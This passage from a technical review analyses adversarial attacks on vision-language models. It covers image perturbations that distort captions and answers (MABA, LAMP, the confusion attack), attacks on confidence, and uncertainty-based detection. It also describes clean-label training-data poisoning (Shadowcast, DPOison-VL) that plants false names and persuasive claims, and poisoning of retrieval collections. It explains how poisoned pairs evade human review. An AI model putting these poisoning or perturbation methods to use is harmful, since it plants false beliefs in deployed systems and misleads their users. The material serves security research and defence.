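It is less clear that $A$ behaves like an adapter. It is trained with CLIP's embeddings and no language model, so it may simply keep the directions in which images and captions agree. As evidence for the resemblance, Li, Yang and colleagues show that MABA reduces the mutual information between images and captions in three CLIP-type models more than other attacks do. But MABA is designed to act on a closely related quantity, and those models have no adapter to a language model.

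### MABA's results on captions and questions

The main test used 1,000 COCO photographs, 5,162 questions about them and a perturbation budget of 16/255. None of the seven open models tested used the same encoder as the surrogate. The baselines were three targeted methods, AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack. GPT-4o scored captions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with human-written ones, giving the most weight to the main objects, then to actions and relationships.

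| Model | Captions, clean | FOA-Attack | MABA | Questions, clean | FOA-Attack | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 56.1 | 57.9% | 44.2% | 40.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 16.4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 31.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.0 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 81.5% | 64.8% | 60.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 73.9 | 47.1 | 26.7 | 76.1% | 59.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5 | 47.2 | 26.9 | 81.0% | 61.2% | 52.4% |
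| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.6 | 43.8 | 29.9 | 80.2% | 61.1% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3 | 79.8 | 43.0 | 27.2 | 79.5% | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| Average | 76.7 | 51.0 | 32.3 | 72.0% | 56.0% | 49.4% |

Li, Yang and colleagues summarise these results as an average fall of 58.37% in caption scores and 31.63% in question-answering accuracy, relative to the clean results. In absolute terms, the average caption score fell by 44 points and accuracy by 23 percentage points.

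The older caption scores, which compare wording, were less reliable. AttackVLM raised MiniCPM-o's CIDEr score from 47.6 to 57.8, even though GPT-4o judged the captions less accurate than before. MABA lowered both scores.

Yes-or-no questions seemed the most resistant. Across the models, MABA lowered accuracy on them from 82.7% to 68.7%, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 35.1% on questions about numbers and from 67.1% to 37.6% on the rest. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest this is because completely reversing the meaning of a prominent object is difficult, but guessing is a simpler explanation. Guessing would get 50% of yes-or-no questions right, and the attack removed 14 of the roughly 33 points above that, or 43%. The other two groups lost similar shares of their accuracy, 40% and 44%.

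MABA also worked on commercial models from 2025.

| Commercial model | Captions, clean | Captions, MABA | Questions, clean | Questions, MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 80.9% | 62.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 | 72.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 | 79.7% | 57.9% |

Claude's caption score fell nearly as much as the other models' did, although earlier Claude models were much harder than their competitors to steer towards a chosen description.

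### Whether the comparison with targeted attacks is fair

Li, Yang and colleagues argue that requiring an attack to reach a target limits its strength. Their experiment isn't a fair test of this, even though every attack had the same perturbation budget.

The scores measure only how much of the original content remains, which MABA is designed to remove, so they don't count a baseline's success in bringing an answer closer to its target. MABA also used a correct caption for each image, and its substitute adapter was trained on the COCO split that supplied the test images. Using a caption is realistic because an attacker would know what their own picture shows, but the overlap means MABA may work less well on images outside the training data.

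Every iterative attack ran for 30 steps. Targeted attacks often need more steps than untargeted ones, as they did in Schlarmann and Hein's tests, so the equal limit may have put them at a disadvantage. In one of MABA's example comparisons, the photograph showed a vase of flowers and the target was a man on a moped. The model still described flowers after each of the three targeted attacks, so they were far from reaching the target.

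The baselines did have one advantage. AnyAttack and FOA-Attack used three surrogate encoders, and MABA used one.

A separate test shows more clearly how much MABA's new parts contribute. Li, Yang and colleagues compared it with three earlier untargeted attacks on models that match images with captions. An attack succeeded if a correct match was no longer the top result. On models other than the surrogate, MABA beat the best earlier attack by 3 to 10 percentage points. The gain is clear but moderate, so some of MABA's larger lead in captioning probably comes from the difference in aims.

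A more direct comparison would give MABA a target and keep the surrogate, images and number of steps the same. Li, Yang and colleagues say this should be possible in theory but leave it for later research.

### Model size, training and defences

A larger language model gave almost no protection. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL had similar caption scores under MABA, and both still received the wrong information from the encoder.

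A larger encoder may make models more robust. The bigger InternVL3 models, whose encoder has 6 billion parameters, were more robust than the smaller ones, whose encoder has 304 million. Their language models were also larger, but Li, Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the encoder because language-model size had made little difference elsewhere. The comparison covers only one family of models, and encoder size can't explain all the differences in robustness. LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-4 Multimodal and MiniCPM-o use the same type of encoder, but their caption scores under MABA ranged from 27 to 43.

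BLIP-2 models whose encoder and adapter had both been trained on COCO captions also resisted MABA better than versions in which only the adapter had been trained. Li, Yang and colleagues infer that knowledge stored in only a few trainable parts is easier to disrupt. However, the more robust versions had also been trained on the exact task used in the test, and training an encoder changes its weights, which could make perturbations created with a public encoder less effective.

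They also propose a trade-off between general ability and robustness, citing the COCO-trained BLIP-2 and LLaVA-OneVision as specialized models that resisted attack. LLaVA-OneVision is a weak example, because their paper lists it among the models trained on video and sets of several images.

Adversarial training was much more effective. The table compares an ordinary model with two that use the robust encoders from Schlarmann and colleagues and from Malik and colleagues.

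| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, MABA | Questions, clean | Questions, MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5% | 60.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 68.5 | 62.6 | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Robust-LLaVA | 68.6 | 66.9 | 65.6% | 64.6% |

The robust models scored about 13 points lower on clean captions. The defence probably doesn't account for all of that gap, because LLaVA-OneVision is newer than the LLaVA models that use the robust encoders. The small losses under MABA make the defence look stronger than it is, because MABA computes its perturbation on an ordinary CLIP encoder instead of attacking the robust model directly.

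### Reusable perturbations for several images

MABA computes a new perturbation for each picture. An attacker computes a universal perturbation only once and can add it to any picture, including ones they had not seen when they computed it.

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) designed universal perturbations for models that read several images together. They imagine an attacker who posts images on social media or places advertisements on a web page. A model may later read these images along with others, in a number and order the attacker can't control. In one illustration, a user asks which of four images contain a dog. The correct answer is A and B, but the model answers C and D, even though the attacker altered only some of the images.

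LAMP learns its perturbations on the open model Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 training examples. It combines five objectives. The first lowers the probability of the correct answer. The second moves the language model's internal representations away from those for clean images. The third changes the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. It measures the largest differences in attention instead of the average, because averaging could hide a strong local change among many small ones.

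The fourth objective spreads the effect to images the attacker has not touched. Let $C$ be the tokens of clean images and text, and $N$ the tokens of perturbed images. If $A^{(l)}_{h,i,j}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in part $h$ of layer $l$, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{spread}}=-\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in N}A^{(l)}_{h,i,j}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of parts in each layer. Minimising this makes clean tokens draw more information from perturbed ones. The fifth objective weakens the connection between an image and its label, such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the image's position.

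Removing the last two objectives lowered LAMP's success rate on Mantis-CLIP by 5 to 11 percentage points on three benchmarks. Two perturbations worked much better than one, but adding more helped little. LAMP was most effective when applied to the first two images in the sequence. This makes sense because later tokens in the language model can draw on earlier ones, but earlier tokens can't draw on later ones.

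With two perturbations and a budget of 12/255, LAMP averaged a success rate of 75.8% across seven open models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. Ishmam and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a success and give no error rate for unaltered images, so the 75.8% may include many ordinary mistakes. The pattern across models suggests that it does, because perturbations normally work best on the model used to create them. LAMP had one of its lowest rates, 71.9%, on that model, Mantis-CLIP, and its highest, 79.9%, on Qwen-VL-Chat. Ishmam and colleagues say the Mantis family is the best open model family at tasks with several images, so the other models may have made more mistakes even without the attack.

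Many of the questions are multiple-choice, and a model guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time. An attack could therefore reach a high success rate by leaving the model with no useful information. The 19.5-point lead over earlier attacks is more reliable than the success rate itself, because the same ordinary mistakes affect the results of both the new attack and the earlier ones.

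Ishmam and colleagues also report that LAMP still succeeded about 70% of the time against two defences. Both defences are meant to stop attackers who send a model many queries, but LAMP sends none to the victim model, so these results don't show how it would fare against adversarial training or image cleaning.

### Near misses, vague answers and invented scenes

Multiple-choice tests can't show what a model would write freely. Li, Yang and colleagues also tested captions, which they grouped by GPT-4o's score, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average share of captions in each group across their seven open models.

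| Score and its meaning | No attack | FOA-Attack | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1: meaning preserved | 71.9% | 30.5% | 15.0% |
| 0.50 to 0.75: partly wrong or vague | 22.1% | 25.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.25 to 0.50: meaning has drifted | 5.4% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| Below 0.25: meaning severely distorted | 0.5% | 23.0% | 45.4% |

Under MABA, 67.6% of captions fell into the two lowest groups. The paper gives an average of 55.3%, apparently because it adds the results for six models and divides by seven. The same error lowers FOA-Attack's share from 43.0% for those six models to 36.9%.

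The groups show how far the captions moved from the original meaning, but a low score could come from either an empty answer or an invented scene. The published examples are mostly invented scenes. One photograph showed a black bird eating an apple in a pot of dirt. After a targeted attack, the model described the bird pecking at food in a bowl, which is close to the truth. After MABA, it described a person in a boat with a large crocodile on top. It described the vase of flowers as a colourful traditional costume against a wooden background.

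The chatbots in 2023 gave a wider range of answers. Bing Chat came close, mistaking a panda's face for a cat's. Bard described an ostrich on a dirt road as two adults and two children walking down the road, so it lost the ostrich but kept the setting. ERNIE Bot described a beetle as a town with lawns. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4V tended to describe perturbed images vaguely instead of refusing them. Both teams chose their examples to illustrate successful attacks, so the examples can't show how common each kind of error is.

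## Making a model uncertain

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, proposed changing an image until the model's probabilities for its next word are as evenly spread as possible. This objective is defined without reference to the image's original content or any false content, whereas MABA and the first attack on Bard pushed a picture away from its original meaning. Hoscilowicz and Janicki suggest that website owners could use such images to stop AI agents from operating on their pages.

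### What entropy measures

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model is about to name the object in a photograph of a cat and has only four words to choose from.

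| cat | dog | car | ball | Entropy (nats) | Most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | cat |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | dog |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.33 | cat |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | four-way tie |

In the first row, "cat" contributes about 0.03 to the entropy and the other three words together contribute about 0.14. The second row moves the 0.97 to "dog", which makes the answer false but leaves the entropy the same, because the formula ignores which word has which probability. In the third row, the model is very uncertain, with entropy close to the maximum, but it still answers correctly if it always picks the most probable word.

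Entropy counts two words as different even when they would lead to the same meaning. A model that is equally likely to start its description with "A", "The", "This" or "Here" has an entropy of 1.39 nats, although all four words could begin an accurate description.

### Raising the entropy of one word

The attacker computes the perturbation on several open models at once. If $p_j$ is model $j$'s distribution for the first token of its answer to image $x$ and prompt $t$, and there are $J$ models, the attacker solves

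$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}H\big(p_j(x+\delta,t)\big).$$

Hoscilowicz and Janicki searched for $\delta$ with projected gradient descent, taking steps that increase the entropy. They computed the entropy over only the 50 most probable tokens, which caps it at $\ln 50$, or about 3.91 nats. Using only five tokens made the attack transfer less well, and using the whole vocabulary made the search unstable.

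The test image was a screenshot of a web page. The four open models came from the Qwen-VL and LLaVA families. One version of the attack could change every pixel. The other, called an Adversarial CAPTCHA, could change only a square patch in the middle of the page, which covered about 9% of the image.

To report the results, they defined the Effective Confusion Ratio, which divides the entropy on the attacked image by the higher of two baselines:

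$$\text{ECR}=\frac{H(f(x_{\text{adv}}))}{\max\big[H(f(x_{\text{clean}})),\,H(f(x_{\text{noise}}))\big]}.$$

The baselines are the unaltered screenshot and the same screenshot with random noise. A ratio above 1 means the attack raised the model's uncertainty more than noise of the same maximum size did. The table gives the best mean over the four models in each test.

| Test | Limit on pixel changes | Best mean ECR | Range over the models |
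|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, whole image | none | 5.08 | 3.69 to 6.84 |
| Full access, whole image | 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.28 to 3.15 |
| Held-out model, whole image | none | 1.65 | 1.03 to 2.08 |
| Held-out model, whole image | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.98 to 1.33 |
| Full access, patch | none | 3.05 | 1.17 to 4.43 |

Pixel changes of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit between 2/255 and 3/255, are hard to see. In the held-out tests, Hoscilowicz and Janicki computed the perturbation on two models from one family and tested it on a model from the other. With the search settings that gave the best means, the attack hardly affected held-out LLaVA-1.6, but another setting with no limit on pixel changes raised the model's ratio to 1.73. The patch hardly affected LLaVA-1.6 even when the attacker had full access to the model.

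The search settings that worked best with full access also transferred poorly. Without a limit on pixel changes, the smallest steps gave a mean of 5.08 with full access but 1.14 on held-out models. The largest steps gave 3.27 with full access and 1.65 on held-out models. The targeted attacks overfit to their surrogate models in a similar way.

A ratio can make a small effect look large. An ECR of 5 could mean that entropy rose from 0.1 to 0.5 nats or from 0.6 to 3.0 nats. At 3.0 nats the model is close to the maximum of 3.91, but at 0.5 nats it could still give one of four possible words an 88% probability. Hoscilowicz and Janicki report that entropy on the unaltered screenshot was below 0.6 nats for every model, but their table gives only ratios. At the held-out ratio of 1.65, a baseline of 0.6 nats would rise to about 1 nat, far below the maximum.

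### The test on commercial models

To test commercial models, Hoscilowicz and Janicki uploaded attacked images to LMSYS Arena, a website where people can try many companies' models, and asked the models to describe them. The barely visible perturbations did not transfer, and the models accurately described the original web page.

With no limit on the changes to the image, several models described things that were not there. GPT-5.1 described a football match, GPT-4o a vending machine, and OpenAI's o3 an educational display titled "Cell factory". Amazon's Nova Pro also invented a scene. xAI's Grok 4 called the picture a jailbreak image and refused to help, while Gemini 3.0 described it as corrupted static or noise.

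This is weak evidence. Hoscilowicz and Janicki did not measure entropy on these models. They read descriptions of single images, so there is no success rate over a set of images, and they counted a success when the description was clearly unrelated to the picture. They also accepted "noise" as a correct description, so the test partly measured how models describe a picture of noise. A person might not have been able to read the web page either. Giving the same models random noise would have shown how often they invent scenes without an attack, but the paper reports this control only for the entropy measurements on open models.

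### Five kinds of failure

Hoscilowicz and Janicki sort the effects into five modes. In "blindness", the model responds that it cannot see the image, as Qwen2.5-VL did when given a page with a patch. In the "subtle" mode, the model recognises the general type of image but gets the content wrong or writes something uninformative. In a "language switch", the output suddenly changes to a non-English script. In the "delusional" mode, the model confidently describes objects that do not exist, as when GPT-5 described a detailed map of central Europe. In a "collapse", the text loses all meaning and repeats itself.

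All five kinds of failure occurred when the attacker had full access to the model. Collapse usually came with the highest entropy, while subtle and delusional answers came with smaller increases. The commercial models mostly gave delusional answers or switched language, and none collapsed or claimed to be blind.

The attack was designed to maximise uncertainty, yet it often produced confident inventions, perhaps partly because its objective covers only the first token. Once the model has picked that token, the rest of the sentence can be easy to predict. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research that describes high-entropy positions as "forks" between different lines of reasoning. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) adds that low-entropy tokens typically just complete words or sentence structure. Suppose a model chooses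 evenly among "map", "kiosk", "match" and "car", then writes 20 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 nats each. The average over the 21 tokens is only 0.16 nats, and the description is fluent whichever word came first.

Other attackers raise the entropy throughout the answer. *Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier entropy attacks did this at every token. The paper's revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports that about 20% of tokens account for a disproportionate share of an attack's influence in the open models tested. An attack on the first token alone may therefore leave many of the influential tokens untargeted.

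Vision-language models also tend to answer when they have no usable picture. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked the images in 9,000 tests on nine open models. In 28.1% of the tests, the model's internal signals reflected the missing image and its output depended on the image, yet it still made up an answer. The models refused in 47.8% of tests overall, but Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98%, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes similar research by Tong and colleagues, who found that models answer questions about images confidently, and often correctly, without receiving any image. A model could also make up an answer when noise removes the original content, although noise is not the same as a blank image.

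A third possibility is that the entropy barely rose when the models invented scenes. LLaVA-1.6 described the page with the patch as two separate photographs, although no patch in the reported tests raised its entropy by more than 17%. The commercial models' entropy is unknown. Sending the same image many times would help distinguish the explanations, because a model's invented scenes should vary more if it is uncertain than if it is confidently mistaken. The published examples include three scenes o3 invented (the educational display, a subway car and a cash machine), but they may have come from different attacked images.

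### A third aim or another untargeted attack

The confusion attack looks untargeted when judged by its results. The attacker doesn't choose the output's content in advance, and an attack on a commercial model counts as successful if the description is unrelated to the picture, which is an untargeted criterion. Most of the five modes also fit, since an invented scene, a claim of blindness and repeated nonsense don't match the original content. A language switch is an exception if the description in the other language is accurate. Hoscilowicz and Janicki contrast their attack with jailbreaks and targeted misclassification, but they don't explain how it differs from untargeted attacks.

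The entropy attack has a different objective from an ordinary untargeted attack. In the second row of the cat table, the model is certain of "dog", which would satisfy an untargeted attacker but gain the entropy attacker nothing. The entropy attacker would prefer the fourth row, where "cat" still has a 25% chance, but an ordinary untargeted objective would keep pushing that chance down. The difference matters to someone who wants to make a system unreliable, because a web agent that reads a button correctly only one time in four is hard to use.

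The entropy objective is distinct from an ordinary untargeted one, but the tests on commercial models show only an untargeted effect. Hoscilowicz and Janicki compared their attack only with clean and noisy images. A direct comparison would run both objectives on the same images with the same budget, then record the entropy and whether the answers were true. The attack counts as a cognitive-bias attack either way, since the definition covers both false and uncertain answers.

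### Attacking confidence and leaving the answer alone

Khanmohammadi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that attackers can target a model's confidence separately from its answers. Their attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones without changing the answers. Earlier researchers had done this to image classifiers, and this attack extends it to whole written answers.

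The experiments used seven methods of measuring confidence, such as the probability of the answer's tokens and small classifiers trained on the model's internal states. Each method was scored by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every wrong answer receives more confidence than every correct one. The median scores for the different models and datasets were between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images. Under attack, they were all 0.09 or lower, and 83 of the 84 combinations of method, model and dataset scored below chance.

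In that test the attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker without this knowledge can lower the model's confidence in answers it seems sure of and raise its confidence in the rest. For the two methods tested this way, scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still below chance.

The damage is clearer in a system that accepts an answer only when the confidence is high enough. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of wrong answers passed on clean images. In the worst case, the attack pushed 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers over the threshold. In a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers about which objects a picture contains, the accuracy of one model's accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After they adjusted for how often the models are normally wrong, an attack aimed at the confidence check made the accepted answers for all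 12 pairs of model and dataset less accurate than they would have been if the system had accepted every answer.

The attack needs white-box access and a new perturbation for each image, and it does not transfer to other models. Checking the answers with a separate model helped while the attacker had no access to that model. The checker's average score was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images built to attack the first model, but it fell to 0.29 when the attacker could use the checker's gradients. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that compare the meanings of several answers to the same question.

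Users more often see the confidence a model states in words. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* that vision-language models' stated confidence often fails to match their accuracy, even without an attack. They add noise to objects in training pictures and teach the model to express less confidence as the noise increases. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that altered prompts can lower language models' stated confidence, but it studies text, so it is only indirect evidence about attacked images.

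### Whether high entropy can warn of an attack

If attacked images reliably made models uncertain, a system could reject any answer with high entropy. The confusion attack should be the easiest to catch this way because it increases entropy. A targeted attack makes the attacker's sentence more probable, so a successful one may produce low entropy.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether a model's uncertainty can identify its wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about attacked images. Across four open models, ordinary entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.674, and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, averaged 0.636. Their own two measures scored 0.836 for conflicting evidence inside the model and 0.861 for missing evidence, but both need access to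 the model's internal values. These scores measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, not attacked images from clean ones.

Prompting the models to indicate uncertainty worked badly. Huang and colleagues added the option "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions about ordinary images and told two models to choose it if they were unsure. Both chose it less than 5% of the time, although they had answered more than a quarter of such questions incorrectly when the option was absent.

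Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate attacked images from clean ones using CLIP-type classifiers, which don't generate text. The classifier's confidence in its top label separated them with an AUROC from 0.58 to nearly 1, depending on the attack, the images and the encoder. With one encoder, the same attack gave 0.58 on one dataset and 0.995 on another, so a confidence threshold that works for one kind of image may fail for another.

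Their own detector compares an image with many general descriptions and checks how the similarities change when the image is slightly altered. On one dataset and encoder, it scored about 0.99 or higher against three attacks that were not designed to evade it. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, it scored between 0.77 and 0.82 when the attacker also tried to evade it.

Models can also be too confident about unattacked images. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that on ambiguous images an overconfident embedding makes the sampled answers too similar, so semantic entropy underestimates the uncertainty. They propose changing the image slightly between samples. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) flags a text prompt when its entropy stays away from the usual level over a stretch of tokens.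 A similar detector for written answers might miss a confusion attack that affects only the first token.

High entropy is therefore a reason to check an answer, but low entropy is a poor reason to trust one.

### Confusion as protection against web agents

Hoscilowicz and Janicki present the attack as a possible defence for websites. An agent that works from screenshots could fail to understand a page with an adversarial patch. They argue that even a plainly visible patch would be a reasonable defence, since its main purpose is to stop the agent from working.

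Website owners have a reason to want new barriers. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) calls existing defences "merely speed bumps" for capable agents and proposes 27 new types of puzzle that should be easier for people than for agents. *VIP* (2025) uses adversarial images more narrowly, to hide chosen regions of a picture from vision-language models. Its perturbations are easier to see in uniform areas, which are common on web pages.

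The evidence for the patch as a defence is still thin. Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested it only on the open models they had used to build it, and the attacks that transferred to commercial models could change every pixel of the image. They did not test agents on multi-step tasks, and they list compression, rendering and small shifts in the image as unsolved problems. The patch would not affect an agent that reads a page's underlying text, and it might mislead an assistant describing the page to a blind visitor.

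## Poisoned training data that teaches a false story

In the cases so far, the attacker altered the picture in the user's question. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead altered pictures in a model's training data, so that the trained model misread unaltered photographs. Poisoning has the same effect on the answer as the other cognitive-bias attacks, but it can reach more people because anyone who shows the model the relevant kind of picture may get the false answer.

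### How a poisoned pair passes inspection

Developers often adapt a vision-language model through visual instruction tuning, which means training it further on images paired with descriptions or questions and answers. They collect some of this data from the web or from crowd workers, so an attacker may be able to insert their own pairs. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could do this but could not control the training.

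An attacker who wants the model to call Donald Trump "Joe Biden" starts with a photograph of Biden, has one model describe it, and has a language model rewrite the description so that it names Biden. The attacker then perturbs the photograph by at most 8/255 until its embedding is close to that of a photograph of Trump. Attackers used the same kind of matching against commercial models.

A person who checks the pair sees a photograph of Biden with a caption about Biden. The language model receives the same caption with an embedding similar to Trump's, and training teaches it to associate them. When a user later uploads a normal photograph of Trump, its embedding is close to the poisoned one, so the model writes about Biden. In the main tests, the vision encoder stayed fixed during training, which helped the attacker because the embeddings did not change. Retraining the encoder at the same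 time might make the poisoned image's embedding less similar to Trump's.

Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the image and the text agree. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker would put a caption about Biden on a photograph of Trump, and a careful reviewer could spot the mismatch.

### A false name and a misleading account

Xu and colleagues tested four pairs of concepts. Two attacks taught the model a wrong name, and two taught it a misleading account.

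| Ordinary picture shown later | What the poisoned pairs appear to show | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Label |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | Label |
| Hamburger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | Persuasion |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Persuasion |

The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 ordinary image descriptions plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs, and tested it on 200 new pictures for each attack. A label attack succeeded if the answer gave the false name and left out the true one. The success rate passed 60% with 30 poisoned pairs. With 50, it was over 95% for Trump and over 80% for the engine light. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks barely changed, so a developer running standard tests would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

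The 50 poisoned pairs equaled 1.4% of the clean dataset. All the tests used the same 3,500 clean pairs, so they don't show whether 50 would be enough in a much larger dataset. If the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs rather than the number, an attacker would need about 14,000 for a dataset of one million.

For the persuasion attacks, Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether the model's answer described the food as healthy or the activity as good for physical health. They report success rates above 50% with 50 poisoned pairs on a second model, MiniGPT-v2. The video-game result needs a baseline, however, because LLaVA-1.5 trained on clean data already described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test pictures. A success rate of 75% on that model would therefore be a gain of only about 25 points.

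The examples show how a misleading account differs from a false name. For a picture of a hamburger and fries, the clean model described the meal as high in calories, unhealthy fats and sodium. One poisoned model described it as healthy, with favourable comments on its tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. For another picture of a burger and fries, it listed broccoli. A user could check these claims by looking at the plate. But in one answer about a girl with a video game, the poisoned model correctly identified the activity and then described it as a fun way to exercise. Looking at the picture would not expose that error, because the scene was identified correctly and only the conclusion was false. Such an answer is a borderline case of a cognitive-bias attack.

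Eleven people assessed the persuasive answers in 18 surveys of 30 answers each, covering a clean model and models trained with 50 and 100 poisoned pairs. Their judgments of whether an answer supported the false claim matched GPT-3.5-turbo's in 99% of cases. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the picture. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent and mostly relevant, though relevance dropped slightly for the junk food.

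Xu and colleagues present these ratings as evidence that the false answers subtly mislead users, but nobody measured whether readers believed them. Participants were told not to mark an answer down for being factually wrong, so the ratings show only that the answers were readable and on topic.

### Other models, cropping and compression

An attacker may not know which model a developer will train, so Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on poisoned images made with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, which have different vision encoders from LLaVA-1.5. The attacks became weaker but generally still worked. Adding more poisoned pairs raised success rates in every case except the junk-food attack built on MiniGPT-v2. Changing the wording of the user's question made little difference.

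Random cropping and resizing of the training images, a common practice that can also disrupt poisoning, did not stop any of the four attacks. JPEG compression stopped one of them from working well. The attacks generally improved when the attacker accounted for the cropping or compression while making the poisoned images. Xu and colleagues did not test any defence designed to counter poisoning.

### Poisoning the examples that teach preferences

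Two years later, *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) reused the Trump and junk-food tasks on newer models and at a different stage of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example has an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The attacker changes only the image's pixels, again by at most 8/255, and leaves the answers and their ranking correct. For a photograph of Biden, for instance, "Joe Biden" is still the preferred answer and "Donald Trump" the rejected one.

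Matching embeddings, as in Shadowcast, worked badly here. Jian and Yang instead chose perturbations by their effect on the training step. Let $g_t$ be the direction of weight change that would most strengthen the model's preference for the true answer on photographs of Trump, and let $g_p$ be the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned examples. The attacker maximises the cosine similarity of $g_t$ and $g_p$. Training moves the weights opposite to $g_p$, so if $g_p$ points the same way as $g_t$, each step on the poisoned examples also weakens the preference for the true answer.

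The table gives success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. For the Trump and traffic light attacks, the poisoned examples amounted to 2% of the 12,283 clean ones, and for the car attack, 5%.

| Training data | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Images with random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Images made by embedding matching | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
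| Unaltered images with swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Jian and Yang's images | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

The random-noise row shows that the perturbation's design caused the damage. The attack also did about as well as swapping the preferred and rejected answers, which a reviewer could notice by reading them.

The poisoning also worked for the misleading account. With 2% of the training data poisoned, Qwen3-VL-2B described junk food as healthy in 97.0% of cases and the larger Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 87.0%. InternVL3.5-8B, which is from another model family, did so in 48.5% of cases, and in 73.5% when 5% of the data was poisoned.

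These high rates depend on the attacker having the exact weights the developer starts from. When Jian and Yang used images made for Qwen3-VL-2B to train three other models, the success rate was between 12.5% and 20.5% for Trump and the car, and between 41% and 59% for the traffic light.

### Targeted poisoning and its untargeted counterpart

Shadowcast is a targeted attack because the attacker chooses both which pictures the model will misread and what it will write about them. An answer that called Trump "a man in a suit" would therefore not count as a success. The attack needs nothing added to the user's picture, unlike a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) narrows this difference by using ordinary concepts in natural images as triggers.

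An untargeted poisoning attack would lower a model's accuracy in general. For example, an attacker could perturb many kinds of pictures so that each has an embedding close to that of a random, unrelated picture. This would be harder to hide because it would lower benchmark scores, which Shadowcast leaves almost unchanged. Poisoning can also be used for protection. *DP^2-VL* (2026) uses it to protect private photo collections.

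In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested targeted and untargeted attacks on retrieval-augmented generation systems. In these systems, a search program finds image-text pairs related to the user's question in a large collection, and the model reads them before answering. The attacker adds pairs to this collection and doesn't need to affect the model's training.

In the targeted attack, the attacker adds one plausible but false image-text pair for each question. For a question about the colour of a black dress, the added pair shows and describes a white one. In the untargeted attack, a few meaningless images have embeddings so close to those of questions in general that the search returns them whatever the user asks. The table gives LLaVA's results on 125 questions that it could not answer without looking something up.

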